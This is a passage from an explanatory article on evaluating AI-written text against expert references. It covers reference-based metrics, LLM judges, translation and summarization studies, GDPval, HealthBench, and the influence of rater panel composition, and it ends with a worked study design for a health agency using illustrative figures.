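Other metrics have similar limits. BLEU measures precision over sequences of words and penalises outputs that are too short, so added background usually lowers the score. BERTScore is fairer to paraphrases because it compares numerical representations of words, so an output can get credit for "physician" where the reference has "doctor". But background with no counterpart in the reference still lowers BERTScore precision.

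### Better references for news summaries

The quality of the references affects how well automatic scores agree with raters. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their news summaries by ranking the systems by automatic score and by human rating, then comparing the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the results for ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

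| Human rating | CNN and Daily Mail references | BBC references |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.54 | −0.27 |
| Coherence | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.30 |

On the BBC articles, systems whose summaries looked more like the references tended to be less faithful. The other four metrics that Zhang and colleagues tested, including BERTScore, also correlated negatively with faithfulness there. This makes sense because raters had found most of the BBC references unfaithful. Raters had found the references coherent, however, and the metrics agreed well with their ratings of coherence.

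The metrics also favoured systems trained on this kind of reference. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, ROUGE-L favoured two older models trained on such summaries, although raters scored the best general-purpose language models higher. Among the general-purpose models alone, a model that led another by more than 0.05 in ROUGE-L usually had better human ratings too.

Zhang and colleagues then recalculated ROUGE-L for the BBC articles, using the freelancers' summaries as references and keeping the same system summaries and human ratings. The metric's correlation with faithfulness ratings became much more positive. This was a small initial test of one metric and one quality. The researchers still warn against treating even good references as the truth, because models may match or exceed the average human writer.

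### Generated summaries as references

If raters prefer generated summaries, researchers might use those as references instead of expert summaries. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* to compare 19 small models on 2,000 news articles. They had two larger models, Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 2 70B, write a two-sentence reference for each article.

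They first checked the method on three existing sets of human ratings, two of them from Zhang and colleagues. BERTScore's average correlation (tau) with relevance ratings was 0.43 using the original references, 0.73 using Qwen's and 0.74 using Llama's. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.43 means that the rankings from BERTScore and the human ratings agree on about 72% of pairs of systems, and a tau of 0.73 means about 87%.

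For coherence, BERTScore's average correlation rose slightly, but ROUGE-L's correlation on the BBC articles fell from 0.68 to 0.50 with Qwen's references and to 0.37 with Llama's. The original BBC references were coherent, so the generated ones had less to improve on.

This method is circular because it scores models by their similarity to other models. Xu and colleagues note that a model may score higher when a related model generated the reference, since the two may produce similar text, so they averaged the scores from both sets of references. Their results show little sign of this advantage for Llama 3.2-3B, which is related to Llama 2. Its average score was 64.2 with Qwen's references and 64.4 with Llama's, while the score for MiniCPM, which belongs to neither family, rose slightly more, from 65.1 to 65.6.

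Averaging doesn't solve the larger problem, which is that a generated reference sets an upper limit just as a human one does. A summary better than Qwen's loses points wherever it differs from Qwen's. The existing human ratings mostly covered older systems, so they can't show whether the method would rank current models correctly.

Similarity to a good reference is also not a reliable check on facts. In one example, a small model's summary of a football match included the false claim that Phil Foden scored twice in the last minute. Its BERTScore was 66.6, only 3.5 points below that of a summary that Xu and colleagues considered comparable to a large model's. They used a separate program to check whether summaries agreed with the articles.

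### Answers written from search results

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, compared automatic scores with human choices on a harder task. They had 34 freelancers and GPT-4o answer the same 301 questions in about 250 words, using 20 passages from a search engine. For each question, the freelancers produced a bulleted list, an essay and a news-style text, and so did the model. The freelancers were not experts, and typically rated their expertise on the topic 1 out of 5. The collection, CrowdRAG-25, contains 903 human answers and 903 generated ones.

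For 65 of the questions, crowd workers compared the answers in pairs on seven qualities, such as coverage and how easy the answers were to follow. Gienapp and colleagues used these choices to rank the six answers to each question, giving 6 points to the best and 1 to the worst. On overall quality, GPT-4o averaged 4.2 and the freelancers averaged 2.8.

The researchers then used the highest-ranked answer to each question as the reference, whoever had written it. GPT-4o probably wrote most of these references, given its higher grades. The researchers ranked the other five answers by their similarity to the reference and compared this ranking with the human one. For overall quality, the correlations were only 0.29 for BERTScore, 0.27 for BLEU and 0.26 for ROUGE-L.

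The metrics did somewhat better when they only had to put the best and worst of the remaining answers in order. For overall quality, BERTScore reached 0.385, meaning it ordered the two answers correctly for about 69% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

The difference in format may be partly responsible, since a list and an essay can make the same points with few shared phrases. A bad reference can't be the main reason, because raters had ranked it above all the other answers. For about a fifth of the pairs, the five raters also reached no majority on most of the qualities, so no metric could have matched their choices closely.

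Gienapp and colleagues advise against reference-based scores for this task and recommend asking people to choose between two answers instead. Workers' agreement on these choices averaged 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha after the researchers removed the least reliable workers. When workers scored each answer separately, agreement was 0.21 after a similar correction.

### Human references in translation

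Machine translation researchers found problems with human references before language models became good at translation. Human translators often follow the word order of the original, which produces a style called *translationese*. A metric that uses such a translation as its reference gives higher scores to machine translations in the same style and lower scores to more natural ones.

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tried to reduce this bias. They asked linguists to paraphrase human German translations of 1,997 English sentences as much as possible without changing the meaning. For example, the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" became a German sentence meaning that the problems in Harlem's churches silence the bells.

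People rated from 0 to 100 how fully each reference expressed the original's meaning. The researchers then used each set of references to rank 22 translation systems by BLEU, and compared these rankings with human judgments of the systems.

| Reference | Human rating of the reference | Agreement of BLEU with raters (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase of the original translation | 81.8 | 0.79 |
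| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Highest-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |

Raters gave the paraphrases lower marks than the translations, but BLEU scores matched human judgments better when the paraphrases were the references. The text that raters like best is therefore not always the best reference. Agreement rose from 0.72 to 0.79, which means that BLEU ordered about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems correctly. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases got lower marks partly because a sentence is harder to check when its structure differs from the original's.

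When BLEU could match words from any of the four versions, its agreement with raters was 0.75, lower than with a single paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues explain that paraphrases share few word sequences with the systems' translations, so adding them to ordinary references hardly changes the score.

Newer systems often translate better than the people who write the references. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition in which people judge machine translations and human references together. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one system did better than the reference, and from English into Serbian the reference was in the fourth group. A metric that rewards similarity to the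 reference could therefore penalise a system for the differences that made its translation better.

The results vary widely by language. Only the human translations ranked first for English into Icelandic and into Japanese, and the Icelandic ones beat the best system by 20 points on a 100-point scale. Different professional agencies wrote the references for different languages, which may explain some of the variation. The organisers had also chosen especially difficult texts.

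For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to encourage translators to edit machine translations, and to have no human reference for many language pairs. It told metric developers to expect some "pseudo-references", which a program produces without a human translator. An edited machine translation probably keeps much of the original system's wording, so a similarity score would give that system and others like it an advantage. The circularity in the news study could therefore affect translation too.

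### Showing the reference to an LLM judge

Unlike metrics that count shared words, an LLM judge can recognise when a text makes the same point as the reference in different wording, and it can accept correct information that the reference leaves out. The reference can also supply facts that the judge would otherwise miss.

An automatic judge without a reference depends on its own knowledge. Kocmi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Command A score the human translations without another reference. Command A gave the Icelandic ones 15 points less than GPT-4.1 did, although human raters had placed them far above every machine translation. The researchers suspect that Command A was wrong, since its developers had not optimised it for Icelandic. In the CrowdRAG-25 study, GPT-4o judged pairs of answers without a reference, and its agreement with human choices on overall quality was below 0.1 on Krippendorff's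 alpha.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic judges of translation with human ratings. One judge, TASER, uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and has versions with and without a reference. The table shows how accurately several judges and metrics ranked whole systems and translations of single passages, averaged over 14 language pairs. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement with human raters.

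| | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of a passage |
|---|---|---|
| TASER with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER without a reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 without a reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| YiSi-1, a similar metric | 0.791 | 0.558 |

The version of TASER with a reference did better than the version without one, especially on single passages. The reference may not explain the whole gain, because the same version also led by 0.528 to 0.493 on single passages for two other language pairs that had no references. The two versions must have differed in some other way, or the lead was partly due to chance.

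GPT-4.1, which saw no references, ranked systems about as well as TASER. Simple metrics with references did best on single passages. Lavie and colleagues had not expected the simple metrics to do so well and could not fully explain it. The passages were longer and harder than in earlier years, which may have affected the results.

Omissions and errors in a reference can also make a judge's scores wrong. Suppose a pharmacist's reference explains how to take a drug but omits a warning about a dangerous combination with another medicine. A judge that checks for the reference's points would give full marks to an answer without the warning. It might even mark down an answer that includes the warning, if the judge's instructions treat additions as irrelevant or unsupported. If the reference contained a mistake, the judge could mark a correct answer wrong.

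How often this happens probably depends on the judge's instructions. A prompt that presents the reference as one good answer leaves the judge more room to reward improvements on it than a prompt that calls it the correct answer. Researchers could measure the effect by deleting a fact from a reference and checking whether answers that omit it then score higher.

A reference also doesn't guarantee that the judge will check carefully. The LLM judge in the 2024 chess study had one and still gave high marks to some commentary that was mostly false.

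### Reasons to keep references

Despite these problems, references are cheap to reuse. Gienapp and colleagues spent about $2,610 on their 903 human answers and about $3,670 on 47,320 human judgments. They would have to pay for more judgments to add another system, but a metric could reuse the same references. Xu and colleagues chose reference-based scoring because people would have needed a very long time to judge every model's summaries of 2,000 articles.

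Formulas such as ROUGE also give the same score every time to the same pair of texts, so a developer can tell whether a new version of a system produces text closer to the reference. Human ratings can change because different people took part or because the same people were more tired.

The best reason to keep expert references is that they may contain information raters don't know to ask for. For example, two generated answers about a drug might both leave out a warning about a dangerous combination. A patient comparing the answers has no reason to notice the omission, but checking them against a pharmacist's reference that includes the warning will show that both lack it.

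Researchers can use this knowledge without penalising every difference from the reference. They can measure how well an answer covers the expert's points, as ACT-Eval does for chess, and check what the answer adds against other sources, as PlainQAFact does for medical summaries. In the Zika example, output B would then lose credit for leaving out breast milk, while output A would lose none for adding background, as long as the background was true.

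## What a win over experts shows, and how to test for it

Claims that a model beats experts usually rest on a win rate. The win rate depends on the raters as well as the texts, so a different panel can reverse the result even when the texts stay the same.

### The same passages before different panels

The contest between MFA writers and prompted models shows how much the result can depend on who judges. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had three expert judges and five lay judges compare each of 150 pairs of passages, and took each group's majority vote as its choice. On writing quality, the experts chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%.

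Suppose another researcher shows the same pairs to a mixed panel, in which a share *p* of the judges are experts. If each judge picks the human passage as often as his or her group did, then

human win rate = 0.440 × (1 − p) + 0.827 × p = 0.440 + 0.387p

The rate passes 50% when p is 0.060 / 0.387, or about 0.16.

| Experts on the panel | Human win rate | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | Readers prefer AI fiction |
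| 10% | 48% | Readers prefer AI fiction |
| 20% | 52% | Readers prefer human fiction |
| 50% | 63% | Readers prefer human fiction |
| All | 83% | Readers prefer human fiction |

With six lay judges, the researcher could report that AI writes better fiction than trained writers. If an MFA writer replaced one of the six, the human passages would come out narrowly ahead.

The threshold is approximate because the two percentages are majority votes, which exaggerate a group's leaning. If the judges voted independently and every pair was equally hard, a single expert would have picked the human passage about 73.5% of the time and a single lay judge 46.8%, and the threshold would fall to about 12%. The lay majority figure also has a margin of error of about 8 points, because it comes from only 150 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 52%. At 36%, the human passages would need a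 panel with about 30% experts to win, and at 52% they would win without any. But the gap between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

The experts and lay judges also favored different models. Of the three prompted models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the experts and GPT-4o did best with the lay judges.

Some results favor the same side whatever the mix of expert and lay judges. After fine-tuning, the experts chose the human passage in 37.8% of 90 pairs and the lay judges in 31.1%. If p is the proportion of experts on the panel, the human passage's share of the choices is 0.311 + 0.067p. This never exceeds 37.8%, so the model wins with any mix of these judges. When researchers report each group separately, readers can see whether a different mix would change the winner.

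### GDPval: models against professionals' work

Panels of professionals judge some of the best-known comparisons between models and experts. For one of these, *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists, with an average of 14 years' experience. Each wrote a task based on real work, attached any files it needed, and supplied a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The experts spent an average of nearly seven hours on each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI published.

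Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabeled work from the expert and the models, typically spending more than an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. Judges rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

That measure counts ties as wins for the model. If ties counted for the experts instead, the experts would score at least 52.4%, so the model was still behind. GPT-5.4 later reached 83%, meaning the judges preferred the expert's work in only 17% of comparisons.

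The design avoids several problems common in older studies. The experts had enough time, the model had the same task, and the judges knew the work. But each expert wrote both the instructions and the reference, which probably helped the expert, because people tend to ask for what they would produce. The instructions also helped the models by giving context that professionals often have to find out for themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. The models also won less often on tasks that took the experts longer.

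Even professional judges may reward appearance. Claude had a higher overall score than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude was strongest on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files, mostly for formatting problems, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Bad formatting in a slide deck is a real fault in professional work, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong, but their ranking isn't a measure of professional knowledge.

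A win rate also counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one as equal losses. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore had other professionals rate how serious GPT-5's losses were. These new raters most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new raters thought GPT-5's work was better than the expert's. The researchers didn't have the experts' losses rated this way, so the study can't show whether professionals make catastrophic mistakes less often.

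### When a losing model still saves time

A model can be useful without winning half of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task alone if the draft isn't good enough. They used the model's win rate *w* as the chance that the draft is good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

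Reviewing a draft took an average of 109 minutes, and doing the task took 404. The model takes only a few minutes, so using it saves time if its win rate is above roughly 109 / 404, or 27%. GPT-5, with a win rate of 39.0%, made the work 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and checking its drafts made the work slower.

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals if nobody checked its work. Most of that advantage disappears once someone has to read the drafts and redo the bad ones. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad draft, and it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that gets through.

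### Rankings without a human competitor

The newest rankings on these tasks compare models with each other, not with professionals. In the November 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866. Elo is a system from chess that calculates ratings from paired comparisons. The scale sets one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, and by the standard Elo formula, Claude's 266-point lead means it should win about 82% of comparisons between the two.

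The ranking lists only models, so it doesn't show how often Claude would beat an accountant or a nurse. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated such a change, noting that researchers could replace the human baseline with stronger models as performance improved. This keeps a benchmark useful for comparing models after they outperform the human baseline. But the ranking alone wouldn't show whether a model rose by improving in ways that may matter little to professionals.

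### HealthBench: physicians' replies and physicians' criteria

HealthBench, also from OpenAI, scores each reply against a list of criteria instead of asking judges to choose between replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic health conversations, and the doctors wrote the criteria for each one. GPT-4.1 checked which criteria a reply met, and its judgments matched doctors' judgments about as often as doctors' judgments matched each other.

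Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored below OpenAI's models on HealthBench. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes the company's claim that models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark". That claim covers only written replies to set examples, and OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't normally answer patients in the style of a chatbot.

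The rubrics came from physicians, so the result shows that physicians' replies left out things physicians want in a good reply. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, reports a median of 11 criteria per HealthBench conversation. A doctor who sends two sensible sentences will probably miss many of them. This is serious if the reply leaves out a warning sign, but not if it leaves out only background the patient doesn't need.

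The intended reader is also unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes conversations with both lay users and clinicians, but *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench doesn't report how many there are of each. An explanation of a common drug may help a patient but waste a doctor's time, so an average over both groups can hide which readers a model serves well. *ClinConsensus* separates the two groups and aims 1,496 of its 2,500 cases at professionals.

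A later version, HealthBench Professional, covers consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot with tools for medical work. About a third of the conversations came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI gave extra weight to the hardest ones. That choice probably lowered the models' scores more than the physicians', so it doesn't explain the models' lead.

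The automatic grader is a greater worry. HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care* reports a warning about the original benchmark from Girish Nadkarni, head of AI at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. He said an AI grader may hide errors it shares with the model it grades. GPT-5.4 is the usual grader for HealthBench Professional, so it probably graded its own replies in the comparison with physicians. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automatic grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with human judges when it assessed capable OpenAI models.

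A comparison with human judges largely answers this objection. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies from people and models, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the physician-written ones on every criterion, including accuracy. The panel also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. Physicians are trained to notice such faults, so polish alone probably doesn't explain the model's lead.

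This experiment is much better evidence than the 2023 study of doctors' replies on Reddit. It supports the claim that a current chatbot writes better replies to health questions than physicians who have time but no AI. It doesn't show that the chatbot would do better in a consultation, where a doctor can examine the patient, or that patients would understand its replies better. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own product, so an independent team should repeat it.

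Models have since improved further on the automatic test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a length-adjusted score of 63.4% for the model on HealthBench Professional. The results include no new physician score, so they show progress among models rather than a new win over doctors.

### Should expert writing remain the gold standard?

Given these results, researchers can keep expert writing as the gold standard, rely on the intended readers' judgments instead, or aim to match the experts' content but not their wording.

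The best argument for keeping expert review is that only experts know what matters. Readers can't notice an omission, such as the missing drug warning, if they don't know what should be there, however many of them take part.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoWToBench*, took this approach to Chinese writing, with professional texts in 12 genres as references. To check the references, three people with master's degrees in relevant fields compared each of the 1,302 human texts with answers from three models, and preferred a model's answer in 137 cases. Feng and colleagues replaced those texts with the preferred answers, so about a tenth of the references are now machine-generated.

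In this check, the human text came first in 89.5% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if all four texts for a task were equally good. However, the researchers had collected the human texts first and then written instructions to match them, partly with the help of a model, so the texts naturally fit their briefs. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o. The result supports careful selection of references, but it isn't a fair test of whether professionals would write better than models when given a new brief.

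The best argument for relying on the intended readers instead of experts is that a text has to work for the people who use it. An expert can't decide for readers whether a sentence is clear. The regular users of marine forecasts who preferred SumTime's wording knew better than the forecasters which version they found easier to read.

Relying on readers works well when they can soon tell whether a text was right. A rig crew finds out within hours whether a forecast of wind at midnight was correct. A patient who follows poor advice about a slow disease may not find out for years, and may never connect the harm with the text. Relying on readers is therefore riskiest in medicine, law and finance, where people most need an expert's knowledge.

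One compromise is to judge a model's text against the content of the expert's text but not its wording. The argument is that experts can list what a text must include and must not get wrong, while readers can judge whether they could follow it. A model then gets credit for explaining a point better than the expert did, but not for leaving it out. HealthBench's rubrics and ACT-Eval's claims about chess moves both follow this idea.

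Grading against a list of criteria has two weaknesses. Some of an expert's knowledge is knowing what to leave out and what to put first, and a list doesn't reward either. A reply that mentions calling an ambulance after ten harmless suggestions may meet every criterion and still be bad. The lists can also include unnecessary criteria, as when the experts in the OpenScholar study asked for background that the questions didn't require.

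A checklist of content does not work for fiction. Chakrabarty and Dhillon gave the MFA writers and the models the same detailed account of what each passage should contain, so the passages differed mainly in their wording, which was what the judges cared about. Passages that experts loved and passages they disliked would have scored about the same on a checklist.

Readers' judgment is enough when they can notice the faults that matter. Otherwise, researchers need expert knowledge in some form. For informative writing, it is better to compare a model's text with an expert's on content than on exact wording, so that a physician's hurried phrasing doesn't lower the standard and a model gains nothing by imitating it. In literature, researchers can only ask people to judge the writing, and they should report whose taste they measured.

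### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can correct most of the problems with these comparisons, but each remedy has a cost and leaves other problems in place.

| Remedy | What it corrects | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission references to the model's brief | Expert texts written for another purpose | High, because experts must write new texts | The brief may suit models better than experts |
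| Turn expert content into rubrics or atomic claims | Penalties for different wording | High at first, then low | Ignores emphasis, and often errors outside the list |
| Match raters to the intended reader | Preferences of the wrong audience | Low for the public, high for specialists | Lay readers miss errors |
| Report results by rater group | Headlines that depend on the panel | Low if the study already has both groups | Doesn't settle which group is right |
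| Score each dimension separately | Weak content hidden by good style | A little more of each rater's time | Halo effects link the scores |
| Control length | Wins due to length alone | Low | May remove useful detail |
| Have specialists mark errors | Plausible mistakes | High | Specialists miss errors and disagree |
| Test outcomes | Text that only seems helpful | High and slow | The test may favour one text |

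In GDPval, each expert product cost an average of $361 at median wages, or about $79,000 for the 220 tasks. Reviewing a model's work for the first time cost $86. Each model had nine comparisons per task, so testing one model would cost about $170,000 if every comparison cost that much. Later comparisons are probably quicker, but judging is still likely to cost more than producing the expert work once a study includes several models.

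Expert judgments of fiction cost less. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid writers $75 per passage and judges $75 to compare ten pairs for quality, so three expert judgments of a pair cost $22.50, less than a third of the price of the human passage. A fiction study that already has suitable texts can add a second panel for little money.

Rubrics are easy to reuse, but how researchers add up the points matters. Suppose one model meets 15 of 30 criteria in each of two medical cases, and another meets 28 in one case and 2 in the other. Both average 50%, although the second model met almost none of the criteria in one case. *ClinConsensus* addresses this by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of 30 criteria, a threshold that physicians helped to set.

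A coverage threshold doesn't catch false additions, so the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis also runs, checks answers against the source documents. An answer that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule is harsh for a long document, but a lawyer would treat an invented clause in a contract the same way.

Researchers can best control for length by setting it in the brief. If they ask the expert and the model for 300 words, both have to select what to include. Shortening a finished text changes its style, and a statistical adjustment can penalise a long answer that needed the space. However, a strict limit may prevent a model from including the explanation that would make its answer useful. Testing two lengths would show whether the result depends on the limit.

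The remedies also work better together. Matching raters to readers shows whether a text suits its audience, but someone else has to find the errors that this audience can't detect. Commissioning new references makes the comparison fairer, but raters may still choose the smoother text. If a study can use only two remedies, they should address different explanations for the win, as new references and error marking do.

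### A worked design: briefings for specialists rated by the public

Suppose epidemiologists at a health agency have written briefings on 100 studies of hospital infections for infection-control staff, who already know the bacteria, drugs and laboratory tests. A model summarises the same studies for the public. When members of the public compare the texts, they prefer the model's in 70% of pairs, and someone proposes the headline "AI explains science better than scientists".

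The agency wants to know whether to use the model for its public briefings, its specialist briefings, both or neither. It could find out as follows:

1. The epidemiologists write a second briefing on each study, this time for adults with a relative in hospital. The model writes one for infection-control staff. Both work from the same sources and keep to the same length, so every study now has an expert text and a generated text for each audience.
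2. Three specialists and five members of the public judge each pair without knowing who wrote which text. They choose the better text overall and score clarity and usefulness separately. The agency reports each group's results on their own.
3. Other specialists mark errors in the public briefings on 50 of the studies and rate how serious each error is.
4. Another group of readers answers questions about the public briefings. Specialists who haven't seen the briefings write these questions from the original studies.
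5. Before collecting any results, the agency decides how many serious errors it would accept and what difference in understanding would matter.

The table shows invented results for the overall choice.

| Expert wrote for | Model wrote for | Public preferring the model | Specialists preferring the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Public | 70% | 20% |
| Specialists | Specialists | 60% | 35% |
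| Public | Public | 55% | 45% |

The top row repeats the unfair comparison, and the two groups reach opposite verdicts on it. When the epidemiologists write for the public, public raters' preference for the model's text falls from 70% to 55%. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the remaining lead could be due to chance. For specialist briefings, the specialists' own choices are most relevant. They prefer the model's text only 35% of the time, so the agency should keep the experts' version.

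For the public briefings, the agency also needs the other two tests. Suppose specialists find a serious error in 12 of the 50 generated texts and 3 of the 50 expert ones, while readers answer 68% of the questions correctly after the generated texts and 66% after the expert ones. Readers then learn roughly the same amount from both versions, but the generated texts contain serious errors more often, so the agency shouldn't publish them unchecked.

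The agency might still use the model for first drafts. An epidemiologist who needs three hours to write a public briefing and half an hour to check one would save most of that time by checking drafts instead, as long as the checks catch the serious errors. The agency could test whether they do by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the checkers find.

If specialists earn $80 an hour and public raters $15, the full study would cost about $68,000:

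- $24,000 for the epidemiologists' 100 new briefings, at three hours each
- $24,000 for the specialists' judgments of all 300 pairs, at 20 minutes per judge
- $3,750 for the public's judgments of the 200 new pairs, at 15 minutes per judge
- $8,000 for two specialists to mark errors in each of 100 texts, at half an hour per text
- $8,500 for the comprehension test, with half an hour to write the questions on each study and half an hour for each of 600 readers

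An agency with much less money could start by showing the original 100 pairs to specialists, which would cost $8,000. In this example, the specialists would prefer the model's text only 20% of the time, which is enough to reject the headline. But the agency would still have to ask the epidemiologists to explain their subject to the public to learn how well they can do it.
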